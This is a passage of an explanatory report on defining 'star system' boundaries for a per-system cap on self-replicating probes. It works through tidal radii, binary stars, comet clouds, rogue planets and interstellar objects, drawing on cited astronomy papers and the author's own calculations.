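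The difference in the number of comets is much smaller than the difference in volume, because comets thin out quickly with distance. Correa-Otto and Calandra start their model cloud with a density that falls as distance to the power −3.5. If such a cloud reaches from 3,000 to 100,000 au, only about five per cent of its comets lie beyond 65,000 au (own calculation). Correa-Otto and Calandra quote a range of 10 billion to a trillion comets for the Sun's cloud, so five per cent would still be 500 million to 50 billion comets.

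The tidal spheres of the Sun and Alpha Centauri overlap heavily. Their radii add up to 3.05 parsecs, but the stars are only 1.34 parsecs apart, so more than half of the Sun's sphere is also inside Alpha Centauri's (own calculation). Each star lies inside the other's sphere, though Alpha Centauri is only 0.01 parsecs inside the Sun's. A probe that used the tidal sphere as a system's boundary could therefore assign the Earth to Alpha Centauri.

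The more accurate ellipsoids reduce the problem but do not remove it. Alpha Centauri lies almost in the plane of the Galaxy's disc, about 44 degrees from the direction of the Galactic centre. Along the line between the two stars, the Sun's ellipsoid extends 1.10 parsecs, which is short of Alpha Centauri, but Alpha Centauri's extends 1.38 parsecs, just far enough to include the Sun (own calculation).

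Only the energy test gives the expected answer for the Earth. The Sun and Alpha Centauri pass each other at about 32 kilometres per second, and the escape speed from Alpha Centauri at the Sun's distance is about 0.11 kilometres per second (own calculation). The Earth therefore moves far too fast to be bound to Alpha Centauri. No comet can be bound to both stars at once, because it cannot move slowly relative to both.

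### How much nearby space belongs to no star?

Gaps between tidal spheres matter as much as overlaps, because a comet in a gap is assigned to no star. A tidal sphere's volume is proportional to its star's mass, so each solar mass adds 10.3 cubic parsecs of tidal sphere, however many stars it is divided among. Jiang and Tremaine use a density of 0.045 solar masses of stars per cubic parsec, based on a 1993 estimate of how common stars of each mass are. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.46, the average number of tidal spheres that contain a given point near the Sun. If systems are scattered at random, the share of space outside every sphere is e^(−0.46), or 63 per cent.

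That density may be too high. It implies 0.14 stars per cubic parsec, but the newer list of 371 stars within 10 parsecs gives 0.089. At the same average mass per star, the density would be 0.028 solar masses per cubic parsec. That figure is probably too low, because older estimates are least reliable for the faintest stars, which contribute little mass. The table gives both cases, and a third with ellipsoids instead of spheres (own calculation).

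| Shape and density of stars | In no star's region | In one | In two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres, 0.045 solar masses per cubic parsec | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| Spheres, 0.028 solar masses per cubic parsec | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Ellipsoids, 0.045 solar masses per cubic parsec | 84% | 15% | 1% |

In every case, most of the space near the Sun lies outside any star's territory, so the Sun and Alpha Centauri are unusually close together. The estimate ignores any clustering of systems, which would increase both the overlaps and the gaps.

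### What a probe would have to measure

A probe using a fixed radius needs only its distance to the star, while one using the midpoint rule also needs the distances to all the neighbouring stars, including faint ones its designers may not have known about. If a dim star were missing from its map, the probe would place the boundary differently.

To find the equal-pull boundary or the tidal radius, the probe also needs to know stellar masses. It can calculate a star's mass by timing the orbit of a planet or companion, or estimate it from the star's brightness and colour. A mass error of 10 per cent moves either boundary by only about 3 per cent (own calculation). The tidal radius also depends on Ω and *A*. Designers can measure these for the Sun's neighbourhood, but they change across the Galaxy. Veras and Evans calculate that, 500 parsecs from the Galactic centre, the longest half-axis for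 a star like the Sun is 0.22 parsecs. Probes that used the values from the Sun's neighbourhood there would make each star's territory about six times too wide. To use the true shape, a probe would also need to know the direction of the Galactic centre.

The energy test also requires the probe to measure its velocity relative to the star, to within some tens of metres per second. Sideways motion is easy to measure. From a comet 0.67 parsecs away and moving sideways at 80 metres per second, the Sun would appear to shift by 25 thousandths of an arcsecond a year, which present-day telescopes can detect. Motion towards or away from the star is harder to measure. A probe could work it out from the colour of the starlight, but the Sun's gravity reddens its light as much as moving away at 636 metres per second would (own calculation). The probe would have to correct for this and for the churning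 of the star's surface before it could detect a difference of 50 metres per second.

The result would stay valid long enough to be useful. At the rate Correa-Otto and Calandra cite, a star passes within about a parsec of the Sun every 50,000 years, while Freitas's factory needs only 1,000 years to grow and build its first probe. Predicting whether a comet will eventually escape is harder, because near the edge of stability the answer can depend on speed differences of a fraction of a millimetre per second. Designers can avoid this problem by having probes test the comet's current Jacobi constant instead of predicting its fate. Two probes with good instruments would then agree about nearly every comet, but they would treat as free some comets that will stay near the star for billions of years.

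## Do stars that orbit each other count as one territory?

A probe can use the energy test to determine which star holds a comet, but not whether a star and its companion count as one unit. If they do, five probes at the companion have already used up the allowance for both stars. This question will come up often, as El-Badry (2024) estimates in *Gaia's binary star renaissance* that about half of all stars belong to binaries.

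### How common are companions?

Heavy stars have companions more often than light ones. In a 2013 review, Gaspard Duchêne and Adam Kraus estimated that about 26 per cent of systems have more than one star when the main star is a red dwarf (the faintest and most common kind), 44 per cent when it resembles the Sun, and at least 80 per cent when it exceeds 16 solar masses. *Binary Stars in the New Millennium* (Chen, Liu and Han, 2023) reports that the share also seems to vary with chemical composition and surroundings, though astronomers have not agreed on this.

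Most stars near the Sun are red dwarfs, so the local share of multiple systems is low. Within 10 parsecs, 92 of the 336 systems (27 per cent) are multiple, but they contain 215 stars and brown dwarfs, nearly half of the total within that distance (own calculation).

The closest known pairs circle each other in five minutes and the widest in about 100 million years, according to El-Badry, so their separations span a factor of about a billion. More than a tenth of Sun-like stars have a companion beyond 100 au. No gap in this range separates close pairs from wide ones. Some early catalogues from Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping satellite, seemed to show a distinct group of very wide pairs, but most of these turned out to be unrelated stars. In better data, the number of wide pairs falls as separation to the power −1.6. If pairs closer than a threshold count as one unit, raising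 that threshold from 5,000 to 10,000 au would therefore merge about a third of the pairs that had counted as two (own calculation).

Many companion stars are still undiscovered, even close to the Sun. *Nearby M&M Binaries Uncovered with the Gaia Multipeak Fraction and Speckle Interferometry* (2026) describes 18 stars, most of them probably within 20 parsecs, whose Gaia images showed signs of a second star. Sharper images showed that 11 of them are pairs of red dwarfs. In *21,864 Unresolved, Low-mass Binaries Identified via Their Overluminosity*, Way, Lépine and colleagues (2026) found thousands of pairs within 100 parsecs by looking for apparently single stars that are too bright for their colour. A probe with a map from Earth would therefore have to recount the stars on arrival.

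Some companions give no light. *Gaia Data Release 4* (Župić, 2026) lists 26 binaries in which a visible star circles a black hole, 23 of them previously unknown, and suggests that the Galaxy may hold 100,000 or more. In such a system, a probe would find one star by counting points of light but two objects by measuring masses, so its designers would have to decide whether a dead star counts as a star.

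### Where can planets and debris orbit?

Three stars at similar distances from one another usually eject one of the three. Lasting systems of three or more stars are nested, with a third star orbiting a close pair from much further out, or two close pairs orbiting each other. Astronomers call these hierarchical multiples. Makarov (2025), in *Distributions of wide binary stars in theory and in Gaia data*, notes that distant companions often belong to such systems.

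A planet can orbit one star of a pair if it stays close to that star, or both stars if it stays far from them. In 1999 Matthew Holman and Paul Wiegert fitted formulas for these limits to simulations of planets that started on circular orbits in the same plane as the stars. For two stars of equal mass on a circular orbit, the formulas give a maximum distance of 27 per cent of the stars' separation for a planet orbiting one star, and a minimum distance of 2.4 times the separation, measured from the stars' common centre, for a planet orbiting both. Most objects between these limits are ejected or hit a star. The gap between the limits is wider if the stars' orbit is elongated.

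Alpha Centauri is an example of a nested system. Its two main stars, A and B, orbit each other every 80 years at an average distance of about 23 au. The third star, Proxima, orbits the pair roughly every 550,000 years at an average distance of about 8,700 au. Applying the formulas first to A and B, then to Proxima and the pair, gives five regions where material could stay for a long time (own calculation).

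| What the material orbits | Where orbits can last |
|---|---|
| A alone | Within 2.7 au of A |
| B alone | Within 2.5 au of B |
| A and B together | About 87 to 1,500 au from their centre |
| Proxima alone | Within about 500 au of Proxima |
| All three stars | Beyond about 32,000 au |

The figures involving Proxima are rough because it is lighter, relative to its companions, than any star in the simulations, but the number of regions does not depend on the exact figures. A nested system of *n* stars has *n* − 1 pairings, and material can orbit any single star or any pairing, so there are up to 2*n* − 1 regions. In two of Alpha Centauri's five regions, material orbits a pairing rather than a single star.

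### How many units is Alpha Centauri?

With a cap of five probes per unit, Alpha Centauri could hold 5 probes or 25, depending on the counting rule (own calculation).

| What counts as one unit | Units | Probes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A group of stars bound together | 1 | 5 |
| Stars less than 1,000 au apart | 2 | 10 |
| A star | 3 | 15 |
| A region where orbits can last | 5 | 25 |

The difference between the two counts grows with the number of stars. Each of the two known quintuple systems within 10 parsecs could hold 5 probes if the limit applies to the whole bound group, or 25 if it applies to each star.

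The threshold of 1,000 au comes from astronomers' usual division between tight and wide binaries. Correa-Otto and Gil-Hutton (2017), in *Galactic perturbations on the population of wide binary stars with exoplanets*, suggest a physical reason for it. After 10 billion years of disturbance by the Galaxy, their simulated pairs were most common at an average separation of about 2,500 au. They take this as a sign that outside disturbances matter little for closer pairs. This is weak support for the threshold, because the peak also reflects the separations the simulated pairs started with.

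A threshold must also specify which distance it uses, because the distance between orbiting stars can change. Alpha Centauri A and B range from about 11 to 36 au apart over each 80-year orbit. If a 20 au threshold applied to their current distance, they would merge into one unit and split again every orbit, about a dozen times while Freitas's factory grew and built its first probe. Proxima's distance from them varies between about 4,300 and 13,000 au, so it would also merge and split at a threshold of 10,000 au, but far more slowly.

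The average radius of the orbit, *a*, is a better measure because it barely changes during an orbit. A probe can calculate it without waiting for the stars to go round, from their present distance *r*, their relative speed *v* and their combined mass *M*:

*a* = 1 ÷ (2/*r* − *v*²/*GM*)

Proxima is now about 13,000 au from the other two stars of Alpha Centauri and moves at about 270 metres per second relative to them. These figures give its orbit an average radius of about 8,700 au, so Alpha Centauri counts as one unit at a threshold of 10,000 au and two at a threshold of 5,000 au (own calculation).

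### The case for counting by star

Each star in a wide pair can have its own planets and asteroids. Correa-Otto and Gil-Hutton's list of wide binaries with known planets includes HD 20781 and HD 20782, two stars about 9,100 au apart. The first has two known planets and the second has one, all within 1.4 au of their star. At the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres per second, ore would take some 2,500 years to travel between the two stars (own calculation). Each star also supplies energy separately. Seen from Proxima, Alpha Centauri A is about a hundred million times fainter than the Sun seen from the Earth (own calculation), so a solar-powered factory near Proxima would have to rely on Proxima's light. If the designers want the number of probes to follow the resources available, each star in such a pair should have its own allowance.

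This reasoning fails for close pairs. When two equal stars orbit each other at 0.1 astronomical units (au), no planet orbiting only one of them can last more than 0.03 au from it. Nearly all the planets, asteroids and comets must therefore orbit both stars (own calculation). Counting by star would give two allowances for one set of asteroids and double the number of probes using it.

Alpha Centauri falls between these cases. Its stars A and B each have room for a few small planets, but any belt of comets 100 au out would circle both. If a unit includes only a star and the material orbiting that star alone, the belt belongs to neither unit. If the belt counts as part of both units, a factory there could use whichever allowance still had room. The energy argument has exceptions too, because a black hole counted as a star would get an allowance but provide no light.

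### The case for counting by bound group

For a probe coming from another system, a bound group is practically one destination. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip from the Sun to Alpha Centauri takes about 44 years, and crossing from A and B to Proxima takes two more (own calculation). One arrival is enough to bring probes to all three stars. If the cap is meant to limit how many separate colonies the senders must watch, or to prevent duplicate exploration, one allowance for the group makes sense. That allowance also covers the belt around A and B and any comets that orbit all three stars.

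However, the allowance does not depend on how much the group contains. A system of five stars gets the same five probes as a single brown dwarf. The first arrivals could also use up the whole allowance at one star of a wide pair, and the cap would then prevent the mission from exploring the other.

Counting by group also requires knowing which stars are bound, which took astronomers a century to establish for the Sun's nearest neighbours. Robert Innes discovered Proxima in 1915. In 2017, Pierre Kervella and colleagues finally measured its speed accurately enough to show with confidence that it orbits Alpha Centauri A and B. They had to correct the colours of the starlight in the same way a probe would to test whether a comet is bound. Proxima's speed was about half the escape speed, which leaves little doubt that it is bound. Wider pairs have lower escape speeds, so the same measurement error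 matters more.

### Telling true pairs from chance ones

The main Gaia catalogue of wide binaries, which El-Badry and colleagues published in 2021, contains about 1.3 million candidate pairs within roughly 1,000 parsecs. The two stars in a pair must be at the same distance from the Sun, within the measurement errors, and move across the sky at nearly the same velocity. The match cannot be exact, because stars that orbit each other move relative to one another. *Testing Modified Gravity Theories via Wide Binaries and GAIA* (Pittordis and Sutherland, 2018) gives the relative speed of typical wide pairs as about 0.3 kilometres per second. Unrelated stars usually differ in velocity by tens of kilometres per second, so few pass the motion test by accident.

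The tests work less well for wider pairs because a larger circle around a star takes in more unrelated stars, while true companions become rarer. According to Makarov, chance pairs dominate the original sample beyond 30,000 au. Gaia cannot measure the distances to the two stars precisely enough to solve this problem. Pittordis and Sutherland give its expected distance error as about 0.3 per cent at 100 parsecs, or 0.3 parsecs, which is 62,000 au (own calculation).

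The catalogue therefore gives each pair an estimated probability of being a chance alignment. Makarov finds that excluding pairs with an estimate above 0.1 apparently removes most false ones. For a study of orbits, Makarov tightened the limit to 0.01 and dropped pairs more than 250 parsecs away, pairs less than two arcseconds apart on the sky, and stars whose measured motion fits a single star poorly. This left 103,169 pairs, about 8 per cent of the original list. Many of the others were excluded only because they were too distant or too poorly measured for that study, so they are not necessarily false.

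*Companion masses of Gaia DR3 AstroSpectroSB1 binaries* (2026) presents a later list of 1,815,389 wide pairs, chosen by a similar method. It leaves out any pair that shares a star with another candidate pair. This removes chance groupings, but it also removes every triple whose three stars Gaia can detect separately. Probes using the list as a map would treat those stars as single and give each its own allowance.

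Better data are coming. Panyos (2026), in *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*, reports that the release of 2 December 2026 draws on 66 months of observations. The previous release, from which both lists of pairs come, draws on 34 months, according to ESA's *Gaia DR4 content*. Longer observation makes measurements of the stars' motions more precise and will settle many doubtful cases. A probe at one of the stars could also measure the distance between them directly, which Gaia cannot do from near the Earth.

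### How a unit can split without any probe acting

Even with perfect measurements, wide pairs would be a problem because they can separate over time. Jiang and Tremaine quote a 1985 estimate by John Bahcall, Piet Hut and Scott Tremaine that two stars like the Sun have an even chance of staying together for 10 billion years if their average separation is 31,000 au. That distance is proportional to the pair's combined mass, so for two red dwarfs of 0.2 solar masses each it is about 6,200 au (own calculation).

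In Jiang and Tremaine's simulations, a pair's survival depended strongly on its starting separation. They followed 50,000 pairs for each starting distance, forming at a steady rate over 10 billion years. Only two of the pairs that began about 3,500 au apart ended up farther apart than their tidal radius, while 70 per cent of those that began about 70,000 au apart ended up more than twice that radius apart.

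Correa-Otto and Gil-Hutton simulated 300,000 pairs modelled on known wide binaries with planets, most of them much less than 30,000 au apart, and found that about 28 per cent broke up in 10 billion years. Passing stars separated 40 per cent of the pairs when they acted alone. The Galaxy's tide separated none by itself, and it reduced the losses when combined with passing stars. Unlike the 1985 estimate, these simulations showed almost no effect of mass on survival, but nearly all the main stars in them were close to the Sun's mass.

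Suppose the rule allows five probes per bound group, and five are working at one star of a wide pair. A passing star then gives the pair enough energy to separate. The second star is now a separate unit with no probes, so the rule permits five more, even though no probe has moved or copied itself. At Correa-Otto and Gil-Hutton's rate, about 28 of every million such pairs would separate in a million years (own calculation). This would almost never happen at a given factory's pair during the thousand years the factory needs to build a probe, but it would happen regularly in a network spread across the Galaxy for millions of years.

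The two stars would look much the same after the split as before it. El-Badry notes that young stars moving apart at 1 kilometre per second are a parsec apart within a million years. Passing stars usually separate a wide pair through many weak tugs, so the two stars move apart more slowly. Jiang and Tremaine give a typical speed of about 0.05 kilometres per second, at which the stars would take 20 million years to drift a parsec apart (own calculation). Further tugs speed up the drift, and Jiang and Tremaine's formula gives a typical separation of roughly 30 parsecs after a billion years (own calculation). In the simulations, most of the pairs that had fully separated were hundreds of parsecs apart by the end, spread out along their path around the Galaxy.

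Some pairs separate and later rejoin. This happened to some of Jiang and Tremaine's escaped pairs when later tugs took energy away from them. If probes had filled both units in the meantime, the reunited pair would hold ten probes under a cap of five. The rule would have to specify whether the surplus probes may keep working, or at least that none of the ten may copy itself. Two unrelated stars could also capture each other and cause the same problem, but Correa-Otto and Gil-Hutton saw new pairs form in far fewer than one per cent of their simulations.

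Counting by star avoids these changes, because a star remains one star whatever happens to its companion. A limit on the average radius of the orbit prevents only some of them. With a limit of 1,000 au, the pairs most likely to break up already count as two units, but a pair just inside the limit can still drift across it.

### Star clusters

If every gravitationally bound group of stars counted as one system, an entire star cluster could hold only five probes. The Pleiades cluster has about a thousand stars, so it could hold about 5,000 probes if each star counted separately. Taken literally, the bound-group rule could also make the whole Galaxy one system with a limit of five probes, because nearly all its stars are bound to it.

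Designers could exclude both by counting only nested groups, in which each star or close pair follows a regular orbit around another. Stars in a cluster don't follow such orbits, because the combined pull of the other stars on each one keeps changing. But clusters also contain binaries, and stars in clusters pass close to other stars much more often than the Sun does. Makarov describes how these encounters can create loosely bound pairs, widen them or break them up. In a dense cluster, a probe that counted nested groups would have to check much more often whether its group still existed.

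## Who holds the comets, rogue planets and interstellar objects that no star clearly owns?

Deciding which stars share an allowance does not settle who holds the comets at the edge of a star's reach, the planets that orbit no star, and the objects passing through. A rule can treat such a body as its own unit, count it as part of the nearest star's unit, or leave it unassigned. If the rule leaves it unassigned, it must also specify whether probes may copy themselves there, because "no more than five per star system" could mean that probes must not copy themselves anywhere else or that they may do so without limit.

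### How far do comet clouds reach?

The Sun's Oort cloud is the only comet cloud whose size astronomers know even roughly. *Capture of exocomets and the erosion of the Oort cloud* (Hanse, Jílková and colleagues, 2017) describes comets on orbits with average radii between about 2,000 and 100,000 au. *Galactic tide and local stellar perturbations on the Oort cloud* (Torres, Cai and colleagues, 2019) puts the cloud's outer limit at about 0.5 parsecs (103,000 au), where the Galaxy's tide and passing stars strip comets away. Both upper figures are close to NASA's largest estimate.

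Several teams have looked for a comet cloud around another star, but nobody has directly seen one. In some discs of dust and rubble around other stars, the amount of starlight absorbed by gas changes over short periods, probably because comets evaporate as they pass close to the star. So other stars have comets, but comets so near a star are weak evidence for a distant cloud. Hanse and colleagues also cite simulations by Sean Raymond and Philip Armitage in which a system that ejects a planet ends up with a cloud only 100 to 1,000 au in size.

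Many stars may have lost any large comet cloud while still in the cluster where they formed. Nordlander, Rickman and Gustafsson (2017), in *The Destruction of an Oort Cloud in a rich stellar cluster*, simulated comets 5,000 to 20,000 au from a young Sun, in clusters that began with 2,000 and 36,000 stars. Practically all of them escaped, and only comets within about 3,000 au would probably have survived. Clusters with about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 members each produce, as a group, similar total numbers of stars, so perhaps two-thirds of stars began in clusters rich enough to destroy an early cloud. A star can still gain a cloud if its planets throw comets outwards after it leaves its cluster, as may have happened with the Sun.

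If other stars do have large clouds, neighbouring clouds nearly touch. Hanse and colleagues assume that a cloud's radius grows with the cube root of its star's mass, as the tidal radius does. If the Sun's cloud reaches 100,000 au, Alpha Centauri's would reach about 126,000 au, leaving a gap of some 50,000 au (own calculation). About every 50,000 years, a star passes within a parsec of the Sun, closer than Alpha Centauri is now. If each passing star had a cloud as large as the Sun's, the two clouds would overlap for about 25,000 years per pass (own calculation).

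Centauri Dreams describes an example from Gregory Matloff in which probes set out for another star only when it passes nearby. A star comes within a light-year of the Sun about every 500,000 years. At that distance the two stars' comet clouds would overlap deeply, so an arriving probe could meet comets from either star. A reader commented on the article that probes could stay in the Oort cloud and drop towards the Sun only when they needed a boost.

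### Do comets change stars?

Comets seldom move from one star to another. Hanse and colleagues ran 288 simulations of another star passing the Sun once, each star with its own comet cloud, and varied the other star's mass, distance and speed. The Sun gained comets only when the other star came within about 100,000 au at no more than about half a kilometre per second. Such slow passes are extremely rare. They conclude that captured comets make up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the Sun's cloud. In a cloud of 100 billion comets, that is one million to ten million (own calculation).

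The Sun loses far more comets than it gains. In simulations of the Sun's whole life, its comet cloud lost 25 to 65 per cent of its mass, mainly to passing stars. Captured comets often escaped again soon after.

Torres and colleagues modelled comet losses from 10 million years ago to 10 million years ahead, under the Galaxy's tide and the pulls of known stars that pass within 2.5 parsecs. About 1.1 per cent of the comets at the cloud's edge moved onto orbits with average radii above 0.5 parsecs. Torres and colleagues call these "transitional interstellar comets" because a further push could free them. The true share is probably higher, because the list of passing stars is incomplete. A rule with a fixed radius of 0.5 parsecs would remove such a comet from the Sun's unit whenever it was beyond that distance, while a rule based on the Sun's tidal radius of 1.35 parsecs could keep it.

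Designers could avoid these changes by assigning each comet to the star where it formed, but a probe could rarely tell which star that was. In 2010 Harold Levison and colleagues concluded that more than 90 per cent of the Sun's comets might have come from other stars in its birth cluster. Hanse and colleagues doubt this because it requires the comet clouds to form early, when gas around the young stars would have hindered the process. The distant body Sedna may also have been captured. Torres and colleagues describe a proposal that another star passed about 340 au from the Sun and left Sedna behind with some 1,400 other bodies. That star left the Sun's neighbourhood long ago, so a probe at Sedna could not check whether the star's allowance was full.

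### What happens when Gliese 710 passes?

Gliese 710, an orange dwarf with about 0.6 times the Sun's mass, will pass through the Oort cloud in about 1.3 million years. Torres and colleagues quote a closest distance of 0.064 parsecs (about 13,000 au), based on Gaia's first data release. Measurements from an earlier satellite had suggested 0.3 parsecs.

Under the midpoint rule, the boundary would then be only 6,600 au from the Sun. About 17 per cent of the Sun's comets would be nearer to Gliese 710 than to the Sun, if their density falls with distance as in Correa-Otto and Calandra's model (own calculation). Most of them would soon return to the Sun's unit. A comet 20,000 au from the Sun in the direction of the closest approach would belong to Gliese 710 for about 13,000 years (own calculation). Freitas's factory could grow and build its first probe in less than a tenth of that time, and it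 could use Gliese 710's allowance to do so even if the Sun's was full.

The energy test would transfer hardly any comets from the Sun to Gliese 710. The star moves at about 14 kilometres per second relative to the Sun, and its escape speed is that high only within about 5 au of it (own calculation). Nearly all the Sun's comets would therefore move past Gliese 710 too fast for it to hold them. The pass would free some comets from the Sun, but most of these would belong to neither star.

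Making every comet its own unit would defeat the purpose of a cap. At five probes per comet, the Sun's 10 billion to a trillion comets could hold 50 billion to 5 trillion probes (own calculation). Barlow's scheme would put about 400 billion in the whole Galaxy if it placed one probe at every star.

The nearest-star rule keeps the number small, but it moves comets between units whenever a star passes. The energy test changes assignments less often but leaves comets that have escaped their stars unassigned.

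### How many rogue planets are there?

Rogue planets give off very little light, so astronomers mostly look for them by gravitational microlensing. When a planet passes in front of a distant star, its gravity bends the star's light and the star briefly looks brighter, for less time if the planet is less massive.

An early survey suggested about two rogue planets of Jupiter's mass per star, but recent work puts the number below 0.25, according to the review *Gravitational Microlensing* (2026). Smaller rogue planets seem much more common. Lee, DeRocco and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistent Missing Mass Problem in Planet Formation*, use survey results that imply about 21 per star with at least a third of the Earth's mass (range about 1 to 49). Hadden and Wu (2025), in *Free Floating or Merely Detached?*, get 20 per star (range 7 to 43). Both papers use the same nine-year survey, so their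 agreement is not independent confirmation. A second survey found a consistent rate, but each survey's rate is based on only 6 to 12 events.

Other evidence suggests that 21 is too high. *Formation of Free-Floating Planets via Ejection* (Guo, Ida and Ogihara, 2025) models how planets around single stars throw one another out, and predicts only 1.2 rogue planets per star over the same range of masses. The model leaves out planets thrown out of double stars, so its figure may be too low. Lee and colleagues compared the planets' total mass with the solid material in the discs where planets form. The best-studied discs hold too little to make all these planets, even if all of it went into planets. Younger discs are heavier but generally still fall short, because planets probably take up only about a tenth of the solids.

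Some apparent rogue planets may also have stars. A planet more than about 10 au from its star can cause a microlensing event that shows no trace of the star. Hadden and Wu simulated systems of planets that disturb one another's orbits, following each system for 100 million orbits of its innermost planet. Neptune-mass planets escaped slowly. A system that started about 10 au from its star took roughly 900 million years to lose one (own calculation). Many other planets ended up hundreds of au out, where they avoided further close encounters. Hadden and Wu estimate that about half the reported rogue Neptunes still orbit a star.

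The same doubt applies to heavier candidates. *A free-floating-planet microlensing event caused by a Saturn-mass object* (2026) attributes one event to a body of about Saturn's mass. Astronomers can look for a host star by searching images for its light. According to *Limits on a Host Star around a Saturn-mass Free-floating Planet Candidate KMT-2024-BLG-0792/OGLE-2024-BLG-0516* (2026), only two published studies had tried to determine the nature of such candidates.

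A map made from Earth could therefore list a planet as starless when it orbits a star. A probe at the planet could easily correct the mistake. At 500 au from a star of half the Sun's mass, the escape speed is about 1.3 kilometres per second (own calculation), so small errors in the measured velocity would seldom matter.

If the rate of 21 per star holds near the Sun, there are about 7,800 rogue planets within 10 parsecs, and on average nearly one is inside the Oort cloud at any time (own calculation). With Lee and colleagues' range, the average number in the cloud would be between 0.04 and 2. A rule that assigned everything within 100,000 au to the Sun would include any rogue planet passing through the cloud, even though it would leave thousands of years later.

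### Should a rogue planet be its own unit?

A rogue planet far from any star has a territory for the same reason a star does. Its tidal radius is about 27,000 au if it has Jupiter's mass and 4,000 au if it has Earth's (own calculation), so it can keep moons. A rule that gives five probes to a solitary brown dwarf but none to a solitary planet of Jupiter's mass with ore-rich moons is hard to justify.

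But the number of units then depends on the smallest planet that counts. The table shows the results for the 371 stars within 10 parsecs, using the power law behind the figure of 21 and assuming five probes per planet (own calculation).

| Smallest rogue planet that counts | Rogue planets per star | Extra probes within 10 parsecs |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the Earth's mass | 21 | 39,000 |
| The Earth's mass | 7.3 | 13,500 |
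| Ten Earth masses | 0.8 | 1,500 |
| Jupiter's mass | 0.03 | 50 |

Counting by system would allow 1,680 probes in the same region. If the minimum were one Earth mass, rogue planets would add about eight times as many probes as all the star systems together. Observations barely limit the number of smaller bodies. *Gravitational Microlensing* gives an upper limit of 14 million per cubic parsec for bodies with a ten-thousandth of the Earth's mass, somewhat lighter than the largest asteroid, Ceres. That limit still allows about 160 million such bodies per star (own calculation).

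Official definitions use a much higher cut-off of about 13 times Jupiter's mass, above which an object can fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *Division F Commission 53 Extrasolar Planets*, a report from the International Astronomical Union, classes objects above this mass that are too light to be stars as brown dwarfs, wherever they are and however they formed. It calls lighter free-floating objects in young clusters "sub-brown dwarfs", "or whatever name is most appropriate". The report says this compromise "did not fully satisfy anyone" in the working group.

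*A review on substellar objects beyond the deuterium burning mass limit* (2018) describes finding a short name for lone objects below the deuterium-burning limit as a dilemma, and lists "planetar" and "free-floating planet" among the candidates. It notes that the definition did not cover such objects when they orbit a brown dwarf. A 2018 amendment added objects orbiting brown dwarfs and required a planet to be much lighter than the body it orbits. The clause on free-floating objects mentions only young clusters, so read literally it gives no name to an old planet drifting alone.

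The deuterium limit is a poor dividing line for a probe. Two solitary bodies of 12 and 14 Jupiter masses could have similar moons, but a rule that counts brown dwarfs would give five probes to the heavier and none to the lighter. The limit also shifts with chemical composition, so a probe could not classify a body near the limit by mass alone.

Assigning rogue planets to the nearest star instead keeps the total low, but the assignments would not last, because a planet drifting among the stars near the Sun would have a different nearest star about every 30,000 years (own calculation). The energy test would leave practically all true rogue planets unassigned.

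### How common are interstellar objects?

Astronomers have discovered three interstellar objects: 1I/'Oumuamua in 2017, 2I/Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in July 2025. *Constraining 1I/'Oumuamua-like objects's size distribution with older, current and future surveys* (Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes, 2026) assumes 0.1 objects per cubic astronomical unit (au) at least as large as 'Oumuamua, which is roughly 200 metres across. This figure is based on a single discovery by the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii, which effectively searched about 9.2 cubic au in just under seven years. At that density, about 11,000 such objects are within 30 au of the Sun, roughly Neptune's distance, at any moment (own calculation).

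An estimate based on Borisov gives only 50 objects larger than 50 metres within 50 au of the Sun. A density of 0.1 per cubic au would put about 52,000 in the same space, even counting only those at least as large as 'Oumuamua (own calculation). The Borisov estimate deserves less weight because nobody has published how much sky the discovery survey covered or how faint an object it could detect.

3I/ATLAS is larger, and the estimated density of objects like it has risen more than twentyfold since its discovery. *Discovery and Preliminary Characterization of a Third Interstellar Object* (2025) gave a density of about 0.0003 per cubic astronomical unit (au), based on the brightness of the whole comet. But dust made the comet look much brighter than its solid nucleus. *Nucleus and Postperihelion Activity of Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2026) used Hubble Space Telescope images to separate the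 nucleus's light from the dust's, and found a nucleus about 1.3 kilometres in radius. A survey can detect a bare nucleus of that size only within a much smaller volume, so one discovery implies that such objects are more common. The new estimate is about 0.007 per cubic au, or an average of three objects within 4.5 au of the Sun.

That may be too high. The same study's extrapolation from 'Oumuamua gives only 0.1 to 0.3 objects of that size in the same volume, though it treats these numbers as lower limits because comets are easier to spot than bare rock. A single discovery is also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an expected number of discoveries from 0.03 to 5.6 (own calculation).

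The implied mass is another reason for doubt. *The Kinematic Age of 3I/ATLAS and its Implications for Early Planet Formation* (2025) used a density of only 0.0001 and still found that each star would have to eject about 10 trillion objects at least as large as 3I/ATLAS. Their total mass would be about a hundredth of the Sun's, which planet formation probably cannot supply. The paper suggests that 100 Earth masses per star is more reasonable, but 3I/ATLAS would then have to be smaller than early estimates. Hubble did find a smaller nucleus, but with the higher density the total is still about 470 Earth masses per star (own calculation). As *Contribution of interstellar objects to local dark matter density* (2026) notes, such totals depend on the cube of the radius, so a modest error in size changes them greatly.

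More discoveries should narrow the range. Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes expect the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile to find between 0.2 and 100 interstellar objects a year, depending mainly on how quickly their numbers fall as size increases.

### Which unit does a visitor belong to?

3I/ATLAS approached the Solar System at 58 kilometres per second. If the Sun's unit has a fixed radius of 100,000 au, the comet entered it about 8,000 years ago and will leave in about 8,000 years. If the unit extends to the tidal radius, the visit lasts about 45,000 years (own calculation). Under the energy test, the comet was never part of the Sun's unit, even when it passed among the planets.

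A rule based on position would also give each star a lot of foreign material. At the density from the Hubble images, about 30 trillion interstellar objects at least as large as 3I/ATLAS are within 100,000 au of the Sun. They would outnumber the Sun's own comets larger than 2.3 kilometres by between 30 and 3,000 to one (own calculation). Even if the density is 20 times too high, the interstellar objects would still be at least as numerous as those comets.

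A probe slowing down from a tenth of the speed of light could match such an object's speed of 58 kilometres per second with little extra effort. For large factories, the object's small size is a bigger obstacle than its speed. If the nucleus of 3I/ATLAS is half as dense as water, its mass is about 4.6 × 10¹² kilograms, less than a tenth of the ore that Freitas's factory mines to build one probe (own calculation). Smaller machines might need less ore.

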